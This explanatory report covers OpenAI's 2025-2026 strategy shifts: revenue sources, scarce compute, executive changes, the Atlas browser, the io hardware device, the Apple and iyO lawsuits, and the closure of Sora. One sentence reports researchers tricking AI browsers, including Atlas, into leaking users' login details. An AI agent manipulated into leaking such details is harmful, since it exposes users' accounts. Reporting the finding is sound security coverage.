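# OpenAI's changes of strategy in 2025 and 2026

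## What does OpenAI sell, and when did it change direction?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It started in 2015 as a research lab and became widely known after it released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that it had also become a global product company and an infrastructure company, and that each of these efforts "could be its own large company" (OpenAI, 2025).

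Over the next nineteen months, OpenAI bought a hardware start-up, launched and later closed a video app and a web browser, and merged its desktop products into one app. It also turned towards business customers and began to sell advertising. In December 2026 it told staff to start judging projects by revenue instead of the number of users. Rivals, scarce computing power, a need for cash and a planned stock market listing all influenced these choices by affecting how the company earns and spends its money.

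### How OpenAI earns its money

ChatGPT is free to use, but people can pay for a monthly subscription to get higher limits or stronger models. Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile by a firm that studies private companies, lists US prices of $8 a month for the cheapest plan, $20 for ChatGPT Plus and $100 to $500 for the heaviest users. In December 2026, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, including 100 million paying subscribers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story.

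Companies buy ChatGPT by the seat, paying a monthly fee for each employee with an account. Sacra lists standard seats at $20 to $25 and premium seats at $100 to $125, while large organisations negotiate their own terms. The fee covers a set amount of use, and a customer that needs more buys credits. Credits matter because of agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's best-known agent is Codex, which writes and tests computer code. An employee who leaves Codex running all day uses far more than a colleague who asks ChatGPT an occasional question, so OpenAI can earn more from a customer without selling it more seats.

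Developers pay OpenAI for direct access to its models, which they build into their own software. OpenAI charges by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, and charges more for tokens the model returns than for tokens the developer sends. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, a model for coding and office work, cost $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million returned. A job with ten million tokens sent and one million returned cost $30. At GPT-4's launch prices in March 2023, which were $30 and $60 per million, the same job would have cost $360. With prices falling this fast, OpenAI's income from developers stays level only if they use far more tokens each year.

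Advertising is OpenAI's newest source of revenue. As of December 2025, the company had not yet tried to sell ads in ChatGPT (Associated Press, 2025). By August 2026, according to Sacra, ads were earning $1 billion a year, about a fortieth of OpenAI's total annualized revenue in July. OpenAI also earns some licensing income, for instance from Microsoft, which uses OpenAI's models in its own products.

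Enterprise revenue is the company's income from business customers, as opposed to individual subscribers and advertising. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told the Associated Press in April 2026 that it had grown from about 20% of total revenue in 2024 to 40% (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic*). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the rival that appears most often in OpenAI's decisions of 2026, and it had built its business on corporate customers from the start.

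### Why a free user costs money

ChatGPT computes each answer afresh on specialised chips, whereas a website can show a stored page to another visitor at almost no cost. OpenAI bears the cost of each answer whether or not the user pays. The industry calls the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run AI models "compute".

Friar told O'Brien that about 95% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users "don't pay anything". The December figures imply a larger audience, of whom about 92% don't pay. Sacra puts the cost of running the models at $8.4 billion in 2025 and gives a projection of $14.1 billion for 2026, or about $16 for each of 900 million users. The typical free user surely costs less than that, since subscribers, agents and developers account for much of the load. But even at $3 a year each, some 850 million free users would cost more than $2.5 billion a year.

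Free users have commercial value, but the income from them is indirect. Some subscribe later, others see advertisements, and many bring the habit to work, so their employers have staff who already know the product. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote to staff in December 2026 that measures such as weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue". *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the memo, which Bloomberg obtained.

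OpenAI's products all share one supply of compute, which cannot grow in a few weeks because new capacity needs buildings, electricity and chips. The company has signed cloud contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle worth close to $690 billion, based on the amounts in Sacra's profile, but these run over many years and are mostly for machines that are not yet running. For now, giving compute to one product usually means taking it from another. A chip that renders a video for one person is unavailable to a business customer's agent or to the researchers training the next model. Chips are not fully interchangeable, since some suit certain tasks better, and one fast version of Codex runs on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras.

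Limited compute constrained Sora, OpenAI's video-generation model and the social app built on it, both when the app opened and when it was about to close. In OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the Sora team promised free use with generous limits "subject to compute constraints", and its only plan for income was to charge for extra videos when demand exceeded supply. Seven months later, with the app about to close, Friar told O'Brien that the company had to make sure its upcoming model "has enough compute".

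### How to read a revenue figure

Most revenue figures cited for OpenAI are annualized. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to twelve months. If a company takes in $2 billion in November, its annualized revenue is 12 × $2 billion = $24 billion, even if it took in only $15 billion over the preceding year and December goes badly. The measure suits a fast-growing company because the past year's total would understate its present size, but it can overstate the size of a company that has just had an unusually good month.

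No accounting rule fixes the length of the period used to calculate annualized revenue. It can be a quarter, a month or a single day, as Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, and OpenAI declined to tell her which it uses. The choice can make a large difference. Sacra gives OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 as $6.7 billion, which annualizes to about $27 billion, and its annualized revenue in July as $40 billion. Rapid growth may explain the whole gap, or part of it may come from a change in what was counted; outsiders cannot tell. The Wall Street Journal attributed the latest annualized figure, about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, to anonymous sources. OpenAI's actual revenue for 2026 will be much lower, given that the first two quarters together brought in $12.4 billion.

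OpenAI's revenue is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two companies count some cloud sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud provider and the provider keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. On certain sales of this kind, OpenAI records only the $80. Anthropic's method increases its reported revenue but not its profit.

### Who made the decisions

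Altman, a co-founder, remained chief executive throughout. In March 2026 he handed oversight of safety and security to colleagues so that he could focus on raising capital and securing data centres. The Information reported the change, and Axios relayed it in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

In May 2025, Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart, accepted the new post of CEO of Applications at OpenAI, in charge of the teams that turn research into products and sales. She announced a medical leave in April 2026. She stepped down on 9 July, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo Steps Down While Battling Chronic Illness*, but stayed on as an adviser.

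In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had hired Denise Dresser, the head of the workplace messaging service Slack, as its first chief revenue officer. She filled in for Simo during Simo's leave, and for Brad Lightcap after he moved out of the chief operating officer role, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026). In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that Dresser was leaving and that Dali Rajic, previously president of the security company Wiz, would succeed her.

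Friar, who joined as chief financial officer in 2024, still held that post in August 2026, as Fortune (2026) noted.

Brockman, the other co-founder in this group, remained president while his job grew. He told reporters in July 2026 that he had spent the previous year on compute and the models (Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). When Simo left, he took over the ChatGPT business. By November, his responsibilities covered sales, compute and products including ChatGPT and Codex, according to reporting by The Information cited by Sacra. This put compute, which was scarce, and the products competing for it under one executive. One of Axios's unnamed sources called the summer's departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. But Brockman publicly praised Dresser's work, and Simo's illness is enough to explain her exit.

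### The decisions in order

In the timeline below, a change of strategy is a decision, public or internal, that moves people or compute between products. This excludes routine model releases, new price plans and the purchase of the talk show TBPN. Simo announced that purchase in April 2026, weeks after telling staff not to be "distracted by side quests", as Axios noted in *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

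Altman and Ive (2025), in *A letter from Sam & Jony*, announced OpenAI's purchase of io, a hardware start-up founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive. The price was $6.5 billion, the most OpenAI had paid for a company until then, according to Kopytoff, Kahn and Oreskovic (2025), in *OpenAI’s hiring of legendary former Apple design boss Jony Ive*. OpenAI's new products in autumn 2025 included a way to use other companies' apps inside a chat and Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* mentions both.

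Changes of priority are harder to document, since most of them reached the public through leaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) relies on anonymous sources with knowledge of Altman's "code red" memo of 1 December 2025. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* repeats news of Simo's "side quests" talk that the Wall Street Journal broke. The exception is Dresser's *The next phase of enterprise AI* (2026), a signed note on OpenAI's own site. It sets out a strategy with two parts: Frontier, a platform on which companies build, run and supervise agents, and the superapp, a single app that combines ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing. Brockman's memo of December 2026 introduced a new main measure, time-discounted revenue, which is the present value of expected future revenue. Under this measure, a dollar due in three years counts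 for less than a dollar due next month.

| Date | Decision | Kind | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | Buys the hardware start-up io | Purchase | Letter by Altman and Ive |
| 30 Sep 2025 | Releases the Sora video app | Launch | Announcement by OpenAI |
| Early Oct 2025 | Opens ChatGPT to other companies' apps | Launch | Announcement, Axios |
| 21 Oct 2025 | Releases the Atlas browser | Launch | Announcement, Axios |
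| 1 Dec 2025 | "Code red": puts off other work to improve ChatGPT | Delay | Leaked memo, Bloomberg |
| Early 2026 | Starts to sell advertising in ChatGPT | Launch | Announcement |
| Mid-March 2026 | Puts coding and business users before "side quests" | Change of priority | Leak from staff meeting, PYMNTS |
| 24 Mar 2026 | Gives notice that Sora will close | Closure | Announcement, Axios |
| 8 Apr 2026 | Builds its business strategy on Frontier and the superapp | Change of priority | Note by Dresser |
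| July 2026 | Merges its desktop apps and adds an office agent, ChatGPT Work | Merger | Announcement |
| Aug 2026 | Shuts Atlas | Closure | Announcement |
| Nov 2026 | Plans to merge ChatGPT's chat and work modes | Merger | Public remarks, Sacra |
| 3 Dec 2026 | Adopts time-discounted revenue as its main measure | Change of priority | Leaked memo, Constantin |

OpenAI's changes up to October 2025 all added a product or a company. Since then, advertising has been the only addition that was not part of a merger. In March and April 2026, OpenAI decided to drop some consumer products and concentrate on coding, business customers and the superapp. Simo set the direction of this refocus in March, though it is often dated to April, when the Sora app went offline. OpenAI had tried to narrow its work before, and the technology analyst Benedict Evans headed his item on the news "OpenAI re-re-refocuses".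 Evans (2026) argued in *22 March 2026* that the 2025 projects had been experiments in search of something more durable than a model that competitors can match.

The two attempts also had different priorities. In December 2025 Altman moved staff to ChatGPT, the consumer product, and postponed work on advertising and agents. By April 2026 agents were central to OpenAI's strategy, and the company was selling advertising.

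## What became of the browser, the hardware device and the other consumer bets of 2025?

OpenAI spent most of 2025 expanding its range of work before it tried to narrow its focus. In November, Fortune (2025) described the company as "diversifying rapidly". Anthropic, by contrast, drew about 80% of its revenue from corporate customers and avoided image and video generation, which take far more compute than text.

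### Why OpenAI spread out

In early 2025 people mostly reached ChatGPT through other companies' products, such as Google's Chrome browser or a phone running Apple's or Google's software. The companies that make this software decide which assistant comes built in, what a rival assistant may see on the screen and how many taps it takes to open it. That control matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot can answer a question from any window, but an agent that books a flight has to read pages, click buttons and use the customer's accounts, and the maker of the browser or operating system can make each step easy or hard.

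Axios interpreted OpenAI's autumn 2025 launches as steps towards its own platform or operating system. The hardware plans had a similar motive. According to ChannelNews' *OpenAI’s First Hardware Device Emerges*, OpenAI wanted a device partly to avoid depending entirely on machines from Apple, Microsoft or Google. It also hoped to use microphones and sensors to gather data that the open internet cannot supply.

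OpenAI's dealings with Apple show the risk of not having its own device, which is that another company decides which AI models the device uses. In June 2024 they announced that Apple would build ChatGPT into the iPhone, iPad and Mac. In January 2026 Apple made a deal with Google to run features such as Siri on Google's Gemini models, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). That deal came too late to explain anything OpenAI bought or launched in 2025.

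Some of the expansion came from how OpenAI picked its projects rather than from its wish for a platform. In her essay *Joining OpenAI at 10*, under the heading "Direction comes from the bottom up", Simo wrote that in most technology companies, product and engineering teams drive most of the innovation, whereas at OpenAI they build on whatever the researchers have just made possible. For example, advances in reasoning and planning had led to an agent that could do hours of work in minutes, and applying the same approach to shopping led to a personal shopping agent.

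A company that works this way finds products that nobody would have planned, but it also ends up with many products that each need a team and a share of the same compute. The Decoder (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that by March 2026 OpenAI's leaders believed that launching as many products as possible at once had left the company vulnerable.

The two explanations suit different bets. Atlas, the hardware device and the apps inside ChatGPT would have given OpenAI more control over the place where people use AI. Sora fits the bottom-up account better, since it began as a research model and later became a social app.

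### How Atlas worked

OpenAI released its Atlas browser on 21 October 2025 for Mac only, and Altman promised versions for Windows and phones as soon as possible. The company built Atlas on Chromium, the open-source engine that also powers Chrome. OpenAI therefore didn't have to write its own code for displaying web pages, and sites designed for Chrome would generally work in Atlas.

OpenAI added an "Ask ChatGPT" sidebar to Atlas, so users could ask about a long article without copying the text into another window. An optional "memories" feature personalised the browser. In agent mode, ChatGPT operated the browser to carry out a task the user set. The user could watch or do something else, with buttons to take back control or stop the agent. Anyone with a Mac could use Atlas, but only Plus and Pro subscribers could use agent mode.

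OpenAI's browser let users decide whether to be logged in to their accounts and offered an incognito mode, which kept browsing out of the history and separate from the user's ChatGPT account. OpenAI also said it would train its models on browsing data only if the user opted in, and never on business customers' data. Axios saw access to more data as one advantage of owning a browser, and these promises limited that access.

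Axios expected Atlas to raise OpenAI's costs without immediately raising revenue, although it might bring in subscribers later. OpenAI offered seven days of higher ChatGPT limits to anyone who made Atlas their default browser and kept it as the default, a modest reward for leaving Chrome, which already held most of the market.

### Killed or absorbed?

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its Atlas browser would stop working on 9 August, less than ten months after its launch. It announced the closure alongside the merged desktop app and ChatGPT Work, and split the browser's functions between two products.

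The desktop app now contains a browser that can visit sites, log in to accounts and download files. Agents can also complete tasks in a separate browser that runs on OpenAI's servers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). A Chrome extension replaced the sidebar. With the user's permission, it reads the current page, answers questions about it and starts longer tasks.

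Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) disputed the many headlines that called the browser dead, arguing that OpenAI had not retreated from it. A plan to merge Atlas with ChatGPT and Codex had been public since March, and the merged app included a working browser. The article conceded that the new features were not a one-for-one replacement for Atlas. But it agreed with the TechCrunch reporter Rebecca Bellan that "the browser is a feature, not the destination", and rejected the idea that OpenAI had come to see Atlas as one of Simo's "side quests".

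OpenAI said the same. James Sun, who announced the closure, wrote that the new features drew on what the company had learned from people who "took a leap of faith on a new browser". His remark is weak evidence, because a company would probably thank its users in either case. The March plan is better evidence, because it shows that OpenAI intended to keep the technology as early as four months before it closed the product.

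The case that OpenAI killed Atlas rests on the browser's purpose, which was to draw people away from Chrome. The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI kills its Atlas browser after just eight months* (2026) that OpenAI no longer had a way to do this, which leaves Google with the browsing data and a competitive edge. OpenAI's own help page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, supports this reading. Bookmarks did not move to the new app automatically, so users had to export them by hand, and the page has step-by-step instructions for loading them into Chrome.

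Poor take-up may have contributed to Atlas's closure. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that some of OpenAI's standalone products had not resonated with customers, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI 'Superapp' to Merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser*. The MacRumors article doesn't name the products, and OpenAI's closure notice gave no usage figures.

OpenAI did absorb the software, so Engadget was right to object to headlines that implied the company had given up on browsing. But OpenAI stopped trying to replace Chrome. Atlas users who installed the extension were back in a Google browser, where Google sets the rules for extensions. OpenAI acknowledged in its notice that browsers need constant security work, and it benefited from the change because Google does that work for Chrome.

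The move did not solve the main safety problem with browsing agents. The Next Web noted that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details. An agent that logs in to accounts from inside the ChatGPT app faces the same kind of attack.

### The io purchase and the dispute over its name

OpenAI's purchase of io, for about $6.5 billion, was a larger commitment than Atlas. Press reports in May 2025 described an all-stock deal, meaning OpenAI gave io's owners OpenAI shares and spent little cash.

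Altman's ambitions for the device leaked within a day or so. He wanted to ship 100 million units faster than any company had shipped that many of a new product, and suggested the deal could add $1 trillion to OpenAI's value, according to MacRumors' *Details Leak About Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Set for 2026 Release* (2025). Ive called the project "a new design movement".

OpenAI's forecasts, as relayed by The Decoder, were far more cautious. They put revenue from hardware and other new products at $100 million in 2026, $1.5 billion in 2027 and $15 billion in 2030. If the first device costs $300, the 2027 figure would equal sales of at most 5 million units, and fewer if other products contribute. The same forecasts put revenue from ChatGPT Enterprise and other business sales at $70 billion in 2030. By these forecasts, OpenAI could drop hardware and lose only a small part of its expected revenue.

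The first problem was a trademark infringement suit over the io name, brought by iyO, a start-up whose products include connected headphones. A federal court in California issued a temporary restraining order on 20 June 2025, a month after OpenAI announced the purchase, and an appeal court upheld it that December. The judges saw a significant risk of reverse confusion, in which customers think a small company's products come from a much larger newcomer. The order barred OpenAI only from using the name to market and sell hardware similar to iyO's, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's OpenAI Device Barred From Using 'io' Name* (2025).

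OpenAI then told the court that it no longer planned to use the name and that its first product would not be a wearable, and asked for the case to end. 9to5Mac reported that the judge, Trina Thompson, was not convinced. In April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) granted iyO a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case continues. OpenAI had already abandoned the brand it lost, but the lawsuit may run into 2028 and also includes a claim of trade secret theft, which iyO added before the injunction.

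### When the device is due

A plan that leaked in May 2025 had OpenAI's hardware device shipping by late 2026, but in February 2026 MacRumors (2026) reported a court filing in which OpenAI said it would not ship before the end of February 2027. Reports about the device's timing often confuse its shipping date with the date of its public unveiling.

OpenAI has officially kept its target of unveiling a device in the second half of 2026. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in January that the company was "on track" to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026). In June Friar said the unveiling would happen before the end of the year. She had tried the device and found it natural and endearing but hard to describe, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI首席财务官谈公司AI设备* (a Chinese news item). In late July Brockman said a "family of devices" was "coming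 soon" but gave no date, according to Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026).

By August 2026 OpenAI had released the Codex Micro, a programmable 13-key keypad for controlling Codex agents. New Atlas' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use* counts it as the company's first piece of hardware. The keypad is an accessory for people who already use Codex at a computer, so it does not reduce OpenAI's dependence on other companies' machines.

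### What the device is

OpenAI has said little about the main device beyond ruling out a wearable, so the descriptions come from leaks, which have become more consistent over time. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) summarises a February 2026 report by The Information, which described a smart speaker with a camera, priced at $200 to $300 and due in early 2027, along with work on a smart lamp and possible AI glasses. In July Bloomberg described a speaker with a camera, a battery, no screen and parts that move on their own, and OpenAI intends it as a humanlike companion, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*.

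By August, the reported device was about the size of a hockey puck, with a hole through the middle, and was expected to cost $300 to $400. The newest full account, an October Bloomberg story that Claims Journal reprinted as *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), describes a doughnut-shaped smart speaker costing more than $300. The separate reports agree on a speaker for the home, and the expected price has risen since February.

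Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple's suppliers, expects OpenAI to make a phone, with production starting as early as the first half of 2027, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Fast-Tracking AI Phone for 2027 Launch, Says Kuo* (2026). His prediction attracted attention because a speaker would put OpenAI in people's homes but leave Apple and Google in control of the phone. Earlier reports had said that OpenAI had no plans for a phone. Kuo's prediction is an outside estimate based on checks with suppliers, and the phone is much less certain than the speaker.

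### Apple's lawsuit

Apple's lawsuit is the greatest threat to the timetable. On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer, accusing them of extracting secrets about product design, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers from former Apple employees. Hundreds of people had left Apple for OpenAI by then. OpenAI replied publicly that it did not have or want Apple's trade secrets. Its lawyers argued that Apple was treating ordinary interviews as theft to stop staff from changing jobs.

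At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction against using Apple's proprietary information. He was less willing to order a search of every device and file store that might hold Apple's secrets, calling it a "huge ask". Levytam (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues, and to have forensic copies made of 14 employees' devices.

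AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) presents this offer as an apparent admission that OpenAI has the secrets, but a company can promise not to use material without conceding that it holds any. OpenAI also told the court that an employee who moved from Apple to OpenAI and back had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased OpenAI device to personal accounts. Apple said it had found no evidence of this.

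The injunction Apple asked for would bar OpenAI from using particular information, not from selling the speaker, and its effect on the product would depend on whether the design or the supply chain relies on any of that information. The suit may do more damage indirectly. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman argued in July that it was already slowing the work, because Apple engineers had become reluctant to interview at OpenAI and suppliers had grown wary. In mid-October, eleven weeks before Friar's deadline for an unveiling, OpenAI was still describing its devices as under development.

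### Pulse, apps inside ChatGPT and erotica for adults

In late September 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, a dashboard of updates that ChatGPT prepared without being asked, based on the user's earlier chats. A person who had been planning a trip might find suggestions for it in the morning. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman's "code red" memo of December 2025 paused further work on Pulse.

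It is unclear what happened to Pulse after that, but OpenAI has not dropped the idea of an assistant that acts without being prompted. In early December 2026 it was extending a set of proactive assistants called "dots" to more subscribers and regions. Dots resemble Pulse but may not be a new version of it.

Apps inside ChatGPT have lasted longer. From early October 2025, users could call up a service such as Spotify or Zillow, a property site, by typing its name in a chat. If people found music and houses this way, ChatGPT would begin to work like an operating system, with other companies' software running inside it. OpenAI was also adding ways to buy goods in a chat. The Decoder lists the apps among OpenAI products that were scrapped or not very successful. But Sacra describes connections to Canva, for designing slides, and Instacart, for ordering groceries, as part of ChatGPT in late 2026,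 though this is little indication of how many people use them.

OpenAI never released its planned support for erotica in ChatGPT. Altman announced on X on 14 October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow it for verified adults from that December. According to *OpenAI's Edison Moment*, by the newsletter writer rokosbas, OpenAI had delayed this "adult mode" twice by April 2026. The Next Web reported in July that the company had shelved it. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI’s ‘Side Quests’* groups it with Sora as a distraction from selling to businesses. But written erotica takes far less compute than video, so a shortage of chips is a poor explanation for shelving it. The work of checking ages and the effect on OpenAI's brand while it was selling to employers are more plausible reasons, though OpenAI has not confirmed either.

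### Which bets OpenAI kept

| Bet | Announced | Position in late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware device | May 2025 | In development, with no shipping before the end of February 2027 | Kept |
| Pulse | Late September 2025 | Unclear; OpenAI is expanding other proactive assistants | Unclear |
| Sora app | 30 September 2025 | Offline since April 2026 | Closed |
| Apps inside ChatGPT | Early October 2025 | Still part of ChatGPT | Kept |
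| Erotica for verified adults | 14 October 2025 | Not released | Shelved |
| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | Functions moved to the desktop app and a Chrome extension | Merged |

Brockman explained the basis for these choices in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an interview about the change of strategy. He said OpenAI was betting on its core language models and wanted to use them for an AI that operates a person's computer to make them more effective at work, and helps them everywhere else. An agent can't do much office work without opening websites, so OpenAI had a reason to keep Atlas's browsing features even after it stopped caring whether people used Atlas itself.

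The rest of the table fits less neatly. Apps that order groceries have little to do with work, and "everywhere else" could cover almost anything. OpenAI shelved erotica even though it would have run on the same language models and in the same ChatGPT app as the features that survived. The software decisions fit a simpler pattern, in which OpenAI stopped running separate consumer apps and kept functions it could put inside ChatGPT, provided they did not interfere with selling to businesses.

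The speaker does not fit that pattern because it is a separate consumer product with no obvious use in an office. OpenAI had already paid for io in shares, so cancelling the device would not recover the purchase price. Until the device ships, it occupies designers and suppliers but needs little of the compute that other products need. Once it is on sale, a customer who pays $300 and talks to the speaker every day will use compute for years but pay nothing more, unless OpenAI also charges a subscription.

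## Why did OpenAI close Sora within seven months?

The Sora app launched on 30 September 2025 and went offline 208 days later. It had used OpenAI's scarce compute from the day it opened. The best-supported explanation for the closure is that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding and business products, and that too few people had kept using Sora to justify running it on them. Copyright trouble, stronger rival models and the planned IPO probably mattered less.

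### From research model to social app

Sora was the idea of Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, two researchers who joined OpenAI in early 2023 to build models that simulate the physical world. OpenAI previewed the first version in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. The fullest account of what followed is *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report that relies heavily on unnamed sources. The Sora team worked separately from the researchers who built ChatGPT's language models, and former employees described it as a startup within a startup. Other researchers could see on an internal dashboard how OpenAI divided its chips. Some were surprised by how large Sora's share was, since video made little money and did not improve the language models.

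In the app, a user typed a description and received a ten-second clip a few minutes later. Users watched one another's clips in a feed much like TikTok's and could remix them, for example by changing the setting or the characters. They could also put themselves in a video by scanning their face and recording a few seconds of their voice (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora Makes Brain Rot. It Could Be Huge*). Altman offered his own likeness, and users put him in absurd and sometimes violent clips.

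OpenAI's staff saw the Sora app shortly before the public did, and their reviews were mixed. Some thought a social app designed to hold people's attention would damage the company's brand, and others worried about safety. Sora still reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, although new users needed an invitation. Axios noted that it passed a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

At first, users could generate copyrighted characters unless the rights holder had opted out. Characters from *Dragon Ball Z*, *Rick and Morty* and *SpongeBob SquarePants* soon appeared, according to Cartoon Brew, and talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. Within days, Altman promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders controls similar to the opt-in rule for people's faces, which already required permission to use a likeness. He warned that the controls would miss some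 clips. OpenAI also removed Martin Luther King Jr. from the app after his estate complained about videos of him.

The second problem Altman raised in his post was that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation". People were making far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for very small audiences. Unlike TikTok, whose users cover the cost of filming their own clips, OpenAI paid to generate every Sora clip, however few people watched it.

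By the end of October, OpenAI was selling extra videos to users who had reached the free limit of 30 a day. Peebles said the company would not have enough chips to keep the free limit that high, according to Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs*. When OpenAI announced the closure, the free limit was about five videos a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* in the newsletter The Batch.

### The Disney agreement

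In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars. The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters, along with costumes, props and settings, but no actors' faces or voices. Disney+ would stream a selection of these videos. Disney would also buy access to OpenAI's models, give ChatGPT to its employees and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with warrants to buy more shares.

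Disney therefore planned to spend the billion dollars on OpenAI shares, not on a fee for the characters. The companies had not completed the transaction, which was conditional on final contracts and board approvals, according to Disney's announcement.

For Disney, the agreement showed that a studio could license its characters to AI companies instead of only suing them. The day before the announcement, Disney had sent Google a letter demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights. The agreement offered OpenAI the legal right to use famous characters and a large corporate customer.

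In February 2026 Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. OpenAI also began testing a business version of Sora, which selected Disney executives were to use for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects. Disney expected to introduce it as early as that spring, according to Jin and Toonkel.

### How OpenAI announced the closure

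OpenAI's public actions in March 2026 gave little sign that it was about to close Sora. On 13 March it withdrew the older Sora 1 from US users, and its forum notice, *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*, said Sora 2 would be the only video tool "going forward". On 23 March it published a 750-word guide to using Sora safely. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* took this as a sign that the decision to close Sora was hurried.

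That evening, Disney and OpenAI teams met to work on a Sora project. Thirty minutes after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, a Reuters report reprinted by BusinessWorld. A person familiar with the matter called it "a big rug-pull". Jin and Toonkel wrote that many Disney executives found out less than an hour before the public announcement on Tuesday 24 March. Both accounts can be true if the project team heard on Monday night and other executives heard the next day.

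Some of the Sora team were surprised too when OpenAI told them about the closure on Tuesday morning, but Reuters also reported that executives had been debating Sora's future for some time. The evidence suggests that a few people discussed it at length before OpenAI abruptly announced the decision, so the safety guide may show only that its writers did not know.

Altman told staff that OpenAI would wind down every product that used its video models. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI to Discontinue Sora App, Video Platform* quotes the Wall Street Journal's first report, which listed the consumer app, the developer version and video inside ChatGPT. The public notice gave no dates, but OpenAI later said it would close the app and website on 26 April and the developer version on 24 September.

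On 24 September 2026, as scheduled, OpenAI shut down the Sora 2 models and the service that ran them, with no direct replacement, according to its developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*. Customers could spend unused Sora credits on Codex, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

No money had changed hands between Disney and OpenAI, according to an Axios source and two people who spoke to Reuters. Michael Traube, a lawyer quoted in Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, speculated that OpenAI might have deliberately delayed the investment paperwork once a closure looked likely. He also noted that an investment of that size takes time to arrange.

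Reuters initially reported that OpenAI and Disney were looking for another way to work together. By 29 March their relationship was "effectively dormant", according to Jin and Toonkel, and Disney was discussing other AI tools with more than a dozen partners.

### How many people used Sora, and what it cost

Jin and Toonkel, using data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, reported that the number of users worldwide peaked at roughly one million soon after the launch and then fell below 500,000. They did not say whether these were daily, weekly or monthly users. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes the peak as daily active users.

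Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, estimated that people downloaded Sora 3.3 million times in November 2025 and 1.1 million times in February 2026, a fall of two-thirds. Other reports give declines of 45% or 75% because they compare different months. Downloads count new installations, which usually fall once the publicity around a launch fades. The user count was a worse sign for the app, because it never returned to the level of the first weeks even though millions of people installed Sora over the winter. Most of those people must therefore have stopped using it.

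Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to one unnamed person who spoke to Jin and Toonkel. That is about $365 million a year, or 0.8% of OpenAI's projected 2026 cash burn of $45 billion. If the loss had stayed the same throughout the app's 208 days, it would have totaled about $208 million. Hughes Hubbard puts Sora's lifetime revenue at $1.4 million to $2.1 million, enough to cover about two days of losses. That range probably leaves out ChatGPT subscriptions, which brought in most of Sora's revenue, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

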